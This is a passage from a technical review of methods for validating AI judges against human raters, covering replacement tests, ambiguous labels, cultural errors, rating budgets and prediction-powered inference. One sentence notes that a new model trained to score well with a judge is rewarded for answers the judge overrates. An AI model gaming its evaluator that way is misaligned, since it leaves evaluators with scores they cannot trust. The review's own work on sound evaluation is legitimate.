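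The test also favours the majority. They prove that when raters choose between labels, a judge that always picks the majority's answer gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing judges. If 40% of people found a joke offensive, such a judge would still label it inoffensive, so it would be a poor substitute for a panel if the evaluator wanted to know about that 40%. They suggest giving minority opinions more weight in such tasks.

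A judge that passes can still rank two similar models in the wrong order. Suppose people prefer Model A to Model B in 52% of pairs, and a judge agrees with them on 95% of pairs. If the other 5% all go to B because the judge is biased towards B's style, A wins only 47% of pairs and the judge ranks B higher. An evaluator can check for this by looking at which model benefits from the judge's mistakes.

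### Current judges

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor to the test. The new test doesn't need the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one of them with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, disagreement (one minus alpha) may rise by at most a tenth. If the human ratings have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04, to 0.56. The judge passes only if the fall is within this limit after allowing for chance.

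Eighteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, were tested as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With standard instructions, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). The result depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Three people | Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two people and GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
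| News summaries | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Moral judgements of everyday conflicts | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Safety of a chatbot's replies (DICES) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

All the judges passed on restaurant reviews, but none did on persuasiveness. Replacing one person's persuasiveness ratings with random ones would have lowered alpha from 0.31 to about 0.10, so Gemini's ratings were no better than random ones as a substitute for a person's.

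The pass rate rises to 47% if each judge gets the best of up to five kinds of instructions. This figure is slightly inflated because each extra kind tried gives a judge another chance to pass by luck. An evaluator should choose the instructions on one set of items and run the test on another.

Some of the passes mean little. If people barely agree with each other, even a judge that answers at random can pass, because there is almost no agreement for it to lower. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha among the human raters is at least 0.2, and at least five of their datasets fall below that.

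Their results for DICES show that a judge can pass overall and still fail with one group of raters. Four of the 11 text judges passed with their best instructions, a clear improvement on the negative scores in JUDGE-BENCH. When the researchers repeated the test within 13 groups of raters, defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed in all of them. The other three failed with Latino raters. With 13 tests per judge, an occasional failure could be chance, so these failures are a reason to collect more ratings from Latino raters rather than proof that the judges misjudge that group's views.

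Omar and colleagues also found that most judges that passed the test raised the panel's agreement, and they suggest that such a judge may be better than another rater. That is plausible when each item has one right answer. But if the evaluator wants to know how opinion divides, a judge that raises agreement hides some of the disagreement the evaluator is trying to measure. For that purpose, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, which a judge fails if it raises agreement too much.

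### When more than one answer is reasonable

Most of these comparisons make raters choose one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that this can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong AI judge. A rater may think both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable labels for a sarcastic comment. People and AI judges may recognise the same ambiguity but choose different labels when they can give only one.

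Suppose 60 of 100 comments are clearly harmless, 10 are clearly toxic, and 30 could reasonably get either label. When people have to choose, they label the 30 borderline comments "not toxic". Judge 1 sorts all the comments correctly into these three groups, but labels the borderline ones "toxic" if it has to choose. Judge 2 never classifies a comment as borderline. It labels all 30 borderline comments "not toxic", along with half of the clearly toxic ones.

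| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when everyone must choose one label | 70% | 95% |
| Agreement when everyone may mark both labels as reasonable | 100% | 65% |
| Clearly toxic comments caught | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

An evaluator who collected single labels would choose Judge 2. That would be a bad choice for a site that wants to review every comment a reasonable person could call toxic.

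Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity on an existing set of online comments. The judge chosen by the usual method performed up to 34% worse than the one chosen by their own method. That figure depends on assumptions about how raters choose between two labels they find reasonable, including that all raters choose in the same way, because existing datasets rarely record how they choose. Asking raters directly is safer, either by letting them tick every reasonable label or by adding a "maybe" option with instructions to use it only when both labels are reasonable.

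### Agreement about a different quality

A judge can agree with human raters and still measure something other than what they are rating. If the fluency and relevance of summaries correlate at 0.7, a judge that perfectly measures fluency alone will also correlate at 0.7 with relevance. Its scores would become misleading once a model began to write fluent but irrelevant summaries.

Chehbouni and colleagues object that researchers usually justify AI judges by their correlation with human ratings, without asking what those ratings measure. They show that later studies followed SummEval's procedure only loosely. SummEval's human raters saw five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5. They were told to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Later studies had AI judges score one summary at a time or compare two, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100.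 One gave no definition of fluency, and another described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for interrupted speech. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that AI judges often apply a criterion differently from how their instructions define it.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, look for such differences by asking which summaries people and judges find hard to score. They had 17 small open models rate SummEval, then described people's and models' scores with separate versions of the same model:

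$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is how strict rater $r$ is, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score high on dimension $d$, such as fluency, and $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to move from score $c$ to the next one. The equation gives an expected score for each rating. A summary is hard to judge on a dimension if its actual scores are far from the expected ones on average.

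The larger judges' and expert raters' estimates of how good each summary was correlated at 0.69, but their estimates of how hard it was to judge correlated at only 0.09. Across all judges and raters, models had more trouble than people with consistency and less with coherence.

The contrast is partly due to noise. Each estimate of difficulty for the experts comes from three scores, while the estimate of a summary's quality uses twelve. The judges were also much weaker than the leading models. The result still gives evaluators a practical reason to look beyond overall agreement, though it doesn't prove that people and judges measure different things. Cong and colleagues could partly predict from the texts which summaries would be easy for people and hard for judges, and an evaluator could send those summaries to human raters.

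### Errors that local people notice

An AI judge may also lack knowledge that locals take for granted. *JuICE* (2026) tested this with 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. They read 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice written by models in English or the country's main language. One story about Bangladesh put its character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another used jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where people associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

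Two native speakers and two AI systems separately marked the errors in each text. The speakers then checked the marked passages, and the researchers kept only those that all the human checkers accepted, 7,470 in total. They used this set to test other judges. The score, F1, combines precision (how many of the passages a judge marks are real errors) with recall (how many of the real errors it finds):

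$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the full set of errors, with a precision of 0.46, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.51. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked. The 48% figure is fairer because earlier Gemini and GPT models had helped to find the errors in the full set, which may favour their successors.

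People also missed many errors, marking an average of 2.26 per text when the final set contains about seven. Even if each of the two speakers averaged 2.26, the AI systems alone must have spotted many of the errors that people then confirmed. Some speakers may have accepted a plausible AI suggestion too readily, but the result suggests that people and AI judges notice different things. Errors of connotation or missing context made up 46.5% of the errors people found, compared with 39% for Gemini and 24% for GPT. Giving the AI judges definitions and examples of these subtler errors helped them find more.

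Evaluators have even less evidence for languages with little written material online. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys a large archive of language-technology research. Of 650 papers that mentioned AI judges, it found only 33 that used them as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource settings, though it searched only titles and abstracts and so would miss some. Only one of the 33 combined verdicts from several different judges. The survey concludes that researchers trust the judges too much, often because the judges agree closely with people in English.

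The survey's main concerns suggest three requirements for an evaluation that uses an AI judge. Speakers of the language should check a sample of the judge's ratings, a good result in one language shouldn't count as evidence that the judge works in another, and the evaluation shouldn't depend on a single general-purpose judge. The first is hard to meet where few qualified raters are available, which is also where people are most tempted to use an AI judge. If nobody can check a judge's ratings in Oshikwanyama, for example, there is little reason to trust its scores.

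### Can an AI judge replace people when human judgement is the target?

An AI judge can stand in for human raters even when their reactions determine the right answer, as long as it predicts those reactions reliably. If a joke is funny because people find it funny, a judge's rating can't make it funny. But a judge that reliably predicts which jokes an audience will like can sort ten thousand of them without people rating each one. Similarly, an exit poll doesn't determine who wins an election, but it can give a good idea of the result before officials count the votes.

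When an AI judge and a representative, attentive human panel differ on whether a joke is funny, its rating is wrong, regardless of the judge's expertise in comedy. Evaluators therefore need to keep asking people after they set up a judge.

An AI judge may predict people's choices well for last year's models and poorly for a new one that writes in a different style. The risk is greater if the developer trained the new model to score well with that judge, because training will have rewarded any answers the judge overrates. People's opinions also change. A word can become an insult within a few years, and users who once enjoyed a chatbot's jokes may get tired of them. A judge trained on older text could keep predicting the old reaction.

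The evaluator should collect fresh human ratings when a new kind of model arrives, when the users change, and from time to time even if neither has happened. The new ratings should cover answers from the latest models, since an AI judge that still does well on the old items may fail on the new ones.

Sometimes a model can't stand in for human raters even if it predicts their judgements accurately. If a site has promised that its members will decide which posts to remove, it breaks that promise by using a model's predictions instead of their votes, just as a government couldn't cancel an election because the polls were accurate.

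### When the judge knows more than the raters

When the target is a fact, an AI judge may provide better evidence than people do. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was right more often than the majority of the human raters who checked the same sentences.

Agreement with raters is a bad way to find an accurate judge. Suppose a rater labels 75% of statements correctly as true or false. A judge that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the rater's, will agree with the rater on only 72.5% of statements. A judge that copies the rater's labels, mistakes included, will agree on 100%, so an evaluator who picks the judge with the highest agreement will choose the one that is right only 75% of the time.

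The replacement tests handle this better because they measure whether the judge matches people as well as another person would. Omar and colleagues checked this on photographs with known labels, where people were right 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of judge and instructions were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But a judge that shares the raters' mistakes can also pass. If the judge repeats a myth about grapes and dogs that most people believe, comparing its answers with theirs won't reveal the error.

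A knowledgeable model can still be a poor judge. *JudgeBench* (2024), not to be confused with JUDGE-BENCH, tests whether judges can pick the correct one of two answers to difficult questions. GPT-4o chose correctly about 57% of the time, little better than chance, even though it was told to work out its own answer first. Current models are much stronger, but they also judge answers from stronger models, whose mistakes are harder to find.

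To show that a judge is better than the human raters, the evaluator needs a check that doesn't depend on either, such as an answer key, a measured outcome or slow work by better-informed experts. Calderon and colleagues recommend dropping the allowance for cost in this case, because the aim is now to find out which is more accurate. The hospital could plant known dosing errors in a set of replies, mix them with correct ones, and count the errors that the judge and the pharmacists each catch and the correct replies that each reject.

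## How many human ratings are needed?

Whether the 960 choices in the hospital's plan are enough depends on what the hospital wants to know, how it spreads them over questions and patients, and the smallest difference that would matter.

Suppose an evaluation has $N$ items and $K$ raters per item. Its average score is uncertain because other items might have been easier or harder for the model, and other raters might have given different scores. If every item gets new raters, the variance of the average is

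$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{NK}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between items' average scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$ is the variance between people's ratings of the same item. Adding items reduces the uncertainty from both items and raters, while adding raters per item reduces only the uncertainty from raters. The table shows four ways to divide 1,000 ratings among items when the item variance is 0.2 and the rater variance is 0.8.

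| Items | Raters per item | Variance of the average | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0010 | ±0.06 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.0018 | ±0.08 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0028 | ±0.10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0208 | ±0.28 |

More items win when the average is the target, as long as new items are free. If preparing an item costs as much as $c$ ratings, the best number of raters per item is

$$K = \sqrt{c \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}}$$

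If the pharmacists' safety check of a pair of replies costs as much as four patients' ratings, four patients should rate each pair.

One rating per item cannot show the spread of opinion on each item, which an evaluator needs for soft labels. Suppose 1,000 jokes get one rating each, and 600 of the ratings are "offensive". The same data could result if every joke divided the public 60 to 40, or if 600 jokes offended everyone and the other 400 offended nobody. For a single joke that offends 60% of people, the estimated split has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points with ten raters, 19 with 25 and 10 with 100.

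### When the same people rate everything

Most evaluations reuse their raters, and a strict rater lowers the score of every item they see. If $R$ different people share the work equally, the variance becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{strictness}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NK}$$

Suppose that 0.2 of the rater variance of 0.8 comes from lasting differences in strictness, and that the same ten people rate all 100 items. The variance is then 0.002 + 0.02 + 0.0006 = 0.0226, eight times the figure for new raters. Adding items cannot bring it below 0.02, because there are still only ten people.

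This problem can exist even when reliability is high. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives a worked example in which trained raters judge whether language learners' wording suits the situation. The average of three raters has a reliability of 0.87. But the variance in strictness between raters is 0.145, so with three raters the average score has a margin of error of at least 0.43, however many responses they rate. The reliability figure excludes these differences because a strict rater doesn't change the order of the responses. Three raters may therefore be enough to rank the responses but too few to estimate the average score that raters in general would give.

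The strictness term disappears if the evaluator only wants to know what these particular people think. The same paper makes this point about panels of AI judges and asks evaluators to state whether their claim covers only the panel or other judges too. A hospital that wants its own three pharmacists' verdict can leave the term out, but it has to include the term when 80 patients represent thousands.

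Strictness also cancels out when every rater judges both models, but a general preference for one model's style doesn't. Suppose the hospital scores a choice of Model 1 as 1, a choice of Model 2 as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and the scores have a variance of 0.20. Of this, 0.04 comes from differences between questions, 0.04 from patients' general preferences for one model, and 0.12 from everything else. With 60 questions and 80 patients, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Treating the 960 choices as independent would understate it as 3 points.

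Giving the same patients twice as many pairs from the same 60 questions would barely reduce the margin. Doubling the number of both patients and questions would cut it to about 5 points.

An evaluator can estimate these variances in a pilot where several people rate the same items, then use the formula to compare possible designs. Psychometricians call this comparison a D-study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies it to AI judges. The choice of judge was most often the largest source of variance there, and repeated runs contributed much less.

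### The best split depends on the metric

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, looked for the fewest ratings needed to show that one model is better than another. They simulated a model whose answers followed the same distribution as people's, and a damaged copy of it. A good evaluation should always show that the copy is worse. They fitted the simulation to five sets of real ratings and tried totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

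The table shows, for one level of damage, the smallest budget that gave a statistically significant result and the number of raters per item that worked best within that budget. The first metric, accuracy, is how often a model matches the majority label. The second, total variation, is the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match the whole distribution of human ratings.

| Ratings used | Accuracy | Total variation |
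|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of a chatbot's replies (DICES) | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness in 21 countries (D3CODE) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Point of view in tweets about jobs | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Job changes mentioned in tweets | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

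The results mostly fit the formulas. One or two raters per item were best for accuracy on four of the five datasets, and many raters were best for the distribution of opinion. The fifth dataset has 12 possible labels, so a single rater will often choose a label other than the most common one.

The numbers for total variation are not safe to copy directly. With 1,000 ratings and 120 raters per item, the evaluation contains only eight items, and the last row has just one. The simulation damaged the weaker model's answers at random, but a real model may fail on drug doses and do well on everything else, and an evaluation with eight items could easily miss that failure. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other kinds of error or check their results with newly collected ratings.

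The best split also depends on whether the goal is to detect a difference or measure its size. At the same budgets, confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight raters per item.

Korn and Welty (2026) advise in *Building better AI benchmarks* that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten raters per item, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. That total won't suit every comparison. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even with 1,000 items, their comparison of average errors needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. They simulated numerical scores and probably subtler differences between the models.

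Both studies also treated every rating as if it came from a different person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption. In the toxicity dataset, the same small group of raters had labelled all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, 5,000 ratings still gave a significant difference in accuracy, but the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were equally good) rose from 0.019 to 0.045.

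### Power, and the cost of comparing groups

The power of an evaluation is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the variance of the estimate must be at most $(\Delta/2.8)^2$. The table applies this to a difference of 0.1, using independent ratings with a variance of 1.

| Question | Ratings needed for each average | Total |
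|---|---|---|
| Does a model's average differ from a fixed standard? | 785 | 785 |
| Do two groups of raters give a model different averages? | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| Is the gap between two models larger in one group than in the other? | 3,140 | 12,560 |

Comparing two groups takes four times as many ratings as checking one average, because both averages are uncertain. Testing whether the groups differ in how much they prefer one model takes sixteen times as many as checking one average. Detecting a difference half as large quadruples every number in the table.

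Recruiting extra Polish readers matters even more here, because a random sample of patients would need 31,400 ratings to include 1,570 from the 5% who read Polish. If both groups rate the same items, differences between items cancel out, so with an item variance of 0.2, each group would need 1,256 ratings instead of 1,570.

The number of raters matters as well as the number of ratings. The smaller DICES set has 23 Black raters and 25 White raters. If strictness has a variance of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the study couldn't reliably detect a gap between these groups smaller than about a third of a standard deviation, even with unlimited conversations. Pandita and colleagues leave the best split for comparing demographic groups to future work.

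### Using AI ratings to stretch a human sample

An AI judge can reduce the number of human ratings needed without replacing people completely. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design:

1. The AI judge rates all $N$ items.
2. People rate a random sample of $n$ of them.
3. The evaluator uses the difference between the human and AI ratings in that sample to correct the AI's average.

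Suppose the AI gives 2,000 replies an average of 4.3 out of 5. On the replies that people also rated, the AI averages 4.4 and people average 3.9. The AI is therefore about 0.5 too generous, and the corrected estimate is 3.8. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

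Here $f$ is the AI's rating of an item and $y$ is a person's. The first part is the AI's average over all the items, and the second is the correction.

A bad AI judge doesn't bias this estimate, but it can make it less precise. If the AI's scores vary as much as people's but are unrelated to them, the correction roughly doubles the variance. A later version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the AI's scores by a weight, which should be close to zero for a useless judge. Kim reaches a similar estimator by treating the absent human ratings as missing data. Kim's estimate remains valid even if the AI predicts badly, because the evaluator knows each item's chance of getting a human rating.

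The saving depends on $R^2$, the squared correlation between human and AI ratings. If $n^*$ is the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without AI, Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give

$$n = \frac{1-R^2}{\dfrac{1}{n^*} - \dfrac{R^2}{N}}$$

In Kim's example, $n^*$ is 200, $R^2$ is 0.7 and the AI rates 2,000 items. The formula gives 0.3 / (0.005 − 0.00035), so 65 human ratings are enough. Adding more AI ratings helps less and less, and the number of human ratings needed never falls below $n^*(1-R^2)$, which is 60 here.

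| Correlation between AI and human ratings | $R^2$ | Human ratings needed with 2,000 AI ratings | Minimum with unlimited AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.1 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 154 | 150 |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.84 | 0.7 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 22 | 20 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the same rule of thumb, that an $R^2$ of 0.7 saves about 70% of the human ratings. It also shows that when the target is an average and the sample is large, no other way of using the same AI scores can save more.

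Disagreement between raters also limits how many human ratings an AI judge can save. A judge that sees only the item can at best predict its average rating, not whether the next rater will be strict. In the example with an item variance of 0.2 and a rater variance of 0.8, even a perfect judge would have an $R^2$ of only 0.2 with individual ratings, so the hospital would still need 160 human ratings, down from 200. AI ratings therefore save fewer human ratings when the evaluation is about contested opinions than when people largely agree.

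A weak judge may not be worth using. Kim argues that even a modest $R^2$ saves some human ratings. But in simulations, Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found negligible gain below an $R^2$ of about 0.2, and recommends at least 0.4. Arawjo also advises at least 30 human ratings for each model or condition, with 15 as the absolute minimum, so the 22 in the last row of the table is too few to be safe.

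An AI judge's scores need correcting even when it agrees closely with people. When Arawjo ran ordinary statistical tests on uncorrected AI scores, false findings on rating scales were most common when agreement with people was high, at around 0.80 to 0.90. A likely reason is that a precise judge with a small bias towards one model produces a small false difference with a narrow margin of error. With noisier scores, the margin would be wider and the tests would be less likely to pick up the same bias.

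To compare two models, the judge has to predict the difference between their scores. Chen and colleagues point out that a judge's predictions can correlate much more or less strongly with this difference than with each model's scores. A judge might correctly predict that both models score lower on hard questions, which gives it a high $R^2$ for each model, but fail to predict which of the two answers people will prefer.

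### Sending people where the AI predicts badly

An AI judge may predict people's ratings better for some kinds of item than for others, so an evaluator can save effort by having people rate more of the items it predicts badly. Kim's example has two categories of 500 items, with an $R^2$ of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes 94 ratings if people rate 33 items in the category that the AI predicts well and 61 in the other. It takes 195 if they rate 150 in the first category and 45 in the second.

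The comparison with 195 overstates the gain. By the same formula, sampling both categories at the same rate would take about 102 ratings, so the best allocation saves only about 8%. The largest saving Kim reports over equal rates is 12.9%, when $R^2$ is 0.8 in one category and 0.1 in the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is barely 2%.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested ideas of this kind on existing human ratings, revealing only the ratings that each method selected. As a starting point, they recommend sorting the items into bins by AI score, drawing the same proportion of items from each bin for people to rate, and averaging the bins' mean human ratings, weighted by bin size. With ten bins and a quarter of the items rated, this reduced the average squared error by 7% to 38% on three datasets of people's preferences, compared with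 sampling without bins.

Correcting the result with the AI scores as well could reduce the error by only another 1% to 5%, even with the best possible weights, because sorting and correcting mostly use the same information.

Liu and colleagues also tried collecting more human ratings in the bins where the AI's scores implied the most uncertainty. They tested this on 19 question-answering systems, where people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Depending on the system, squared error fell by as much as 49.5% or rose by as much as 71.7%. In the worst case, the AI's scores implied near certainty that the evidence supported the answers in the top bin, so the method cut the human ratings there from 25 to 5. People had found support for only 77% of those answers. An evaluator should therefore decide where to collect more human ratings by measuring how well the AI has predicted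 them, not by how confident it seems.

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the approach by dividing a budget between people and several AI judges, moving from cheap judges to more accurate ones as the budget grows. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the approach to leaderboards. It concludes that a leaderboard has to keep collecting human votes, because even a very accurate judge can't reproduce every individual choice.

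### What can go wrong

The estimate of $R^2$ usually comes from a small pilot and may be wrong. With 30 items, a measured $R^2$ of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.47 to 0.85. If the hospital plans for 0.7 and collects 65 human ratings, but the true value is 0.5, it gets the precision of only 126 human ratings instead of 200. Kim advises planning with a cautiously low value. If the hospital planned for 0.47, it would collect 112 human ratings.

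The items that people rate also have to be chosen at random. If people rate only short replies, and the AI judge is too generous to long ones, the correction will miss that bias. The evaluator can sample some items more heavily than others, as long as each item's chance of selection is known and the calculation adjusts for it. Changing the judge's instructions after looking at its mistakes on the sample causes a similar problem, because the judge will then do better on those items than on the rest. Arawjo therefore recommends tuning the judge on separate items.

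Kim's formulas use one human rating per item and treat human ratings as the gold standard and disagreement between raters as noise. The method estimates an average and can't show how opinion divides on each item. It also doesn't remove the uncertainty from having few raters. If five people supply all 65 ratings and the variance in strictness between raters is 0.2, differences in strictness alone add 0.04 to the variance of the average, eight times the total variance the hospital was aiming for.

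The corrected average reflects the views of whoever supplied the human ratings. If all 65 come from English readers, 2,000 AI ratings will give the hospital a more precise estimate of what English readers think, but no information about Polish readers. To estimate Polish readers' views with the same precision, the hospital would need a separate sample of them. If the AI predicted their ratings with an $R^2$ of only 0.2, that sample would need 164 ratings.
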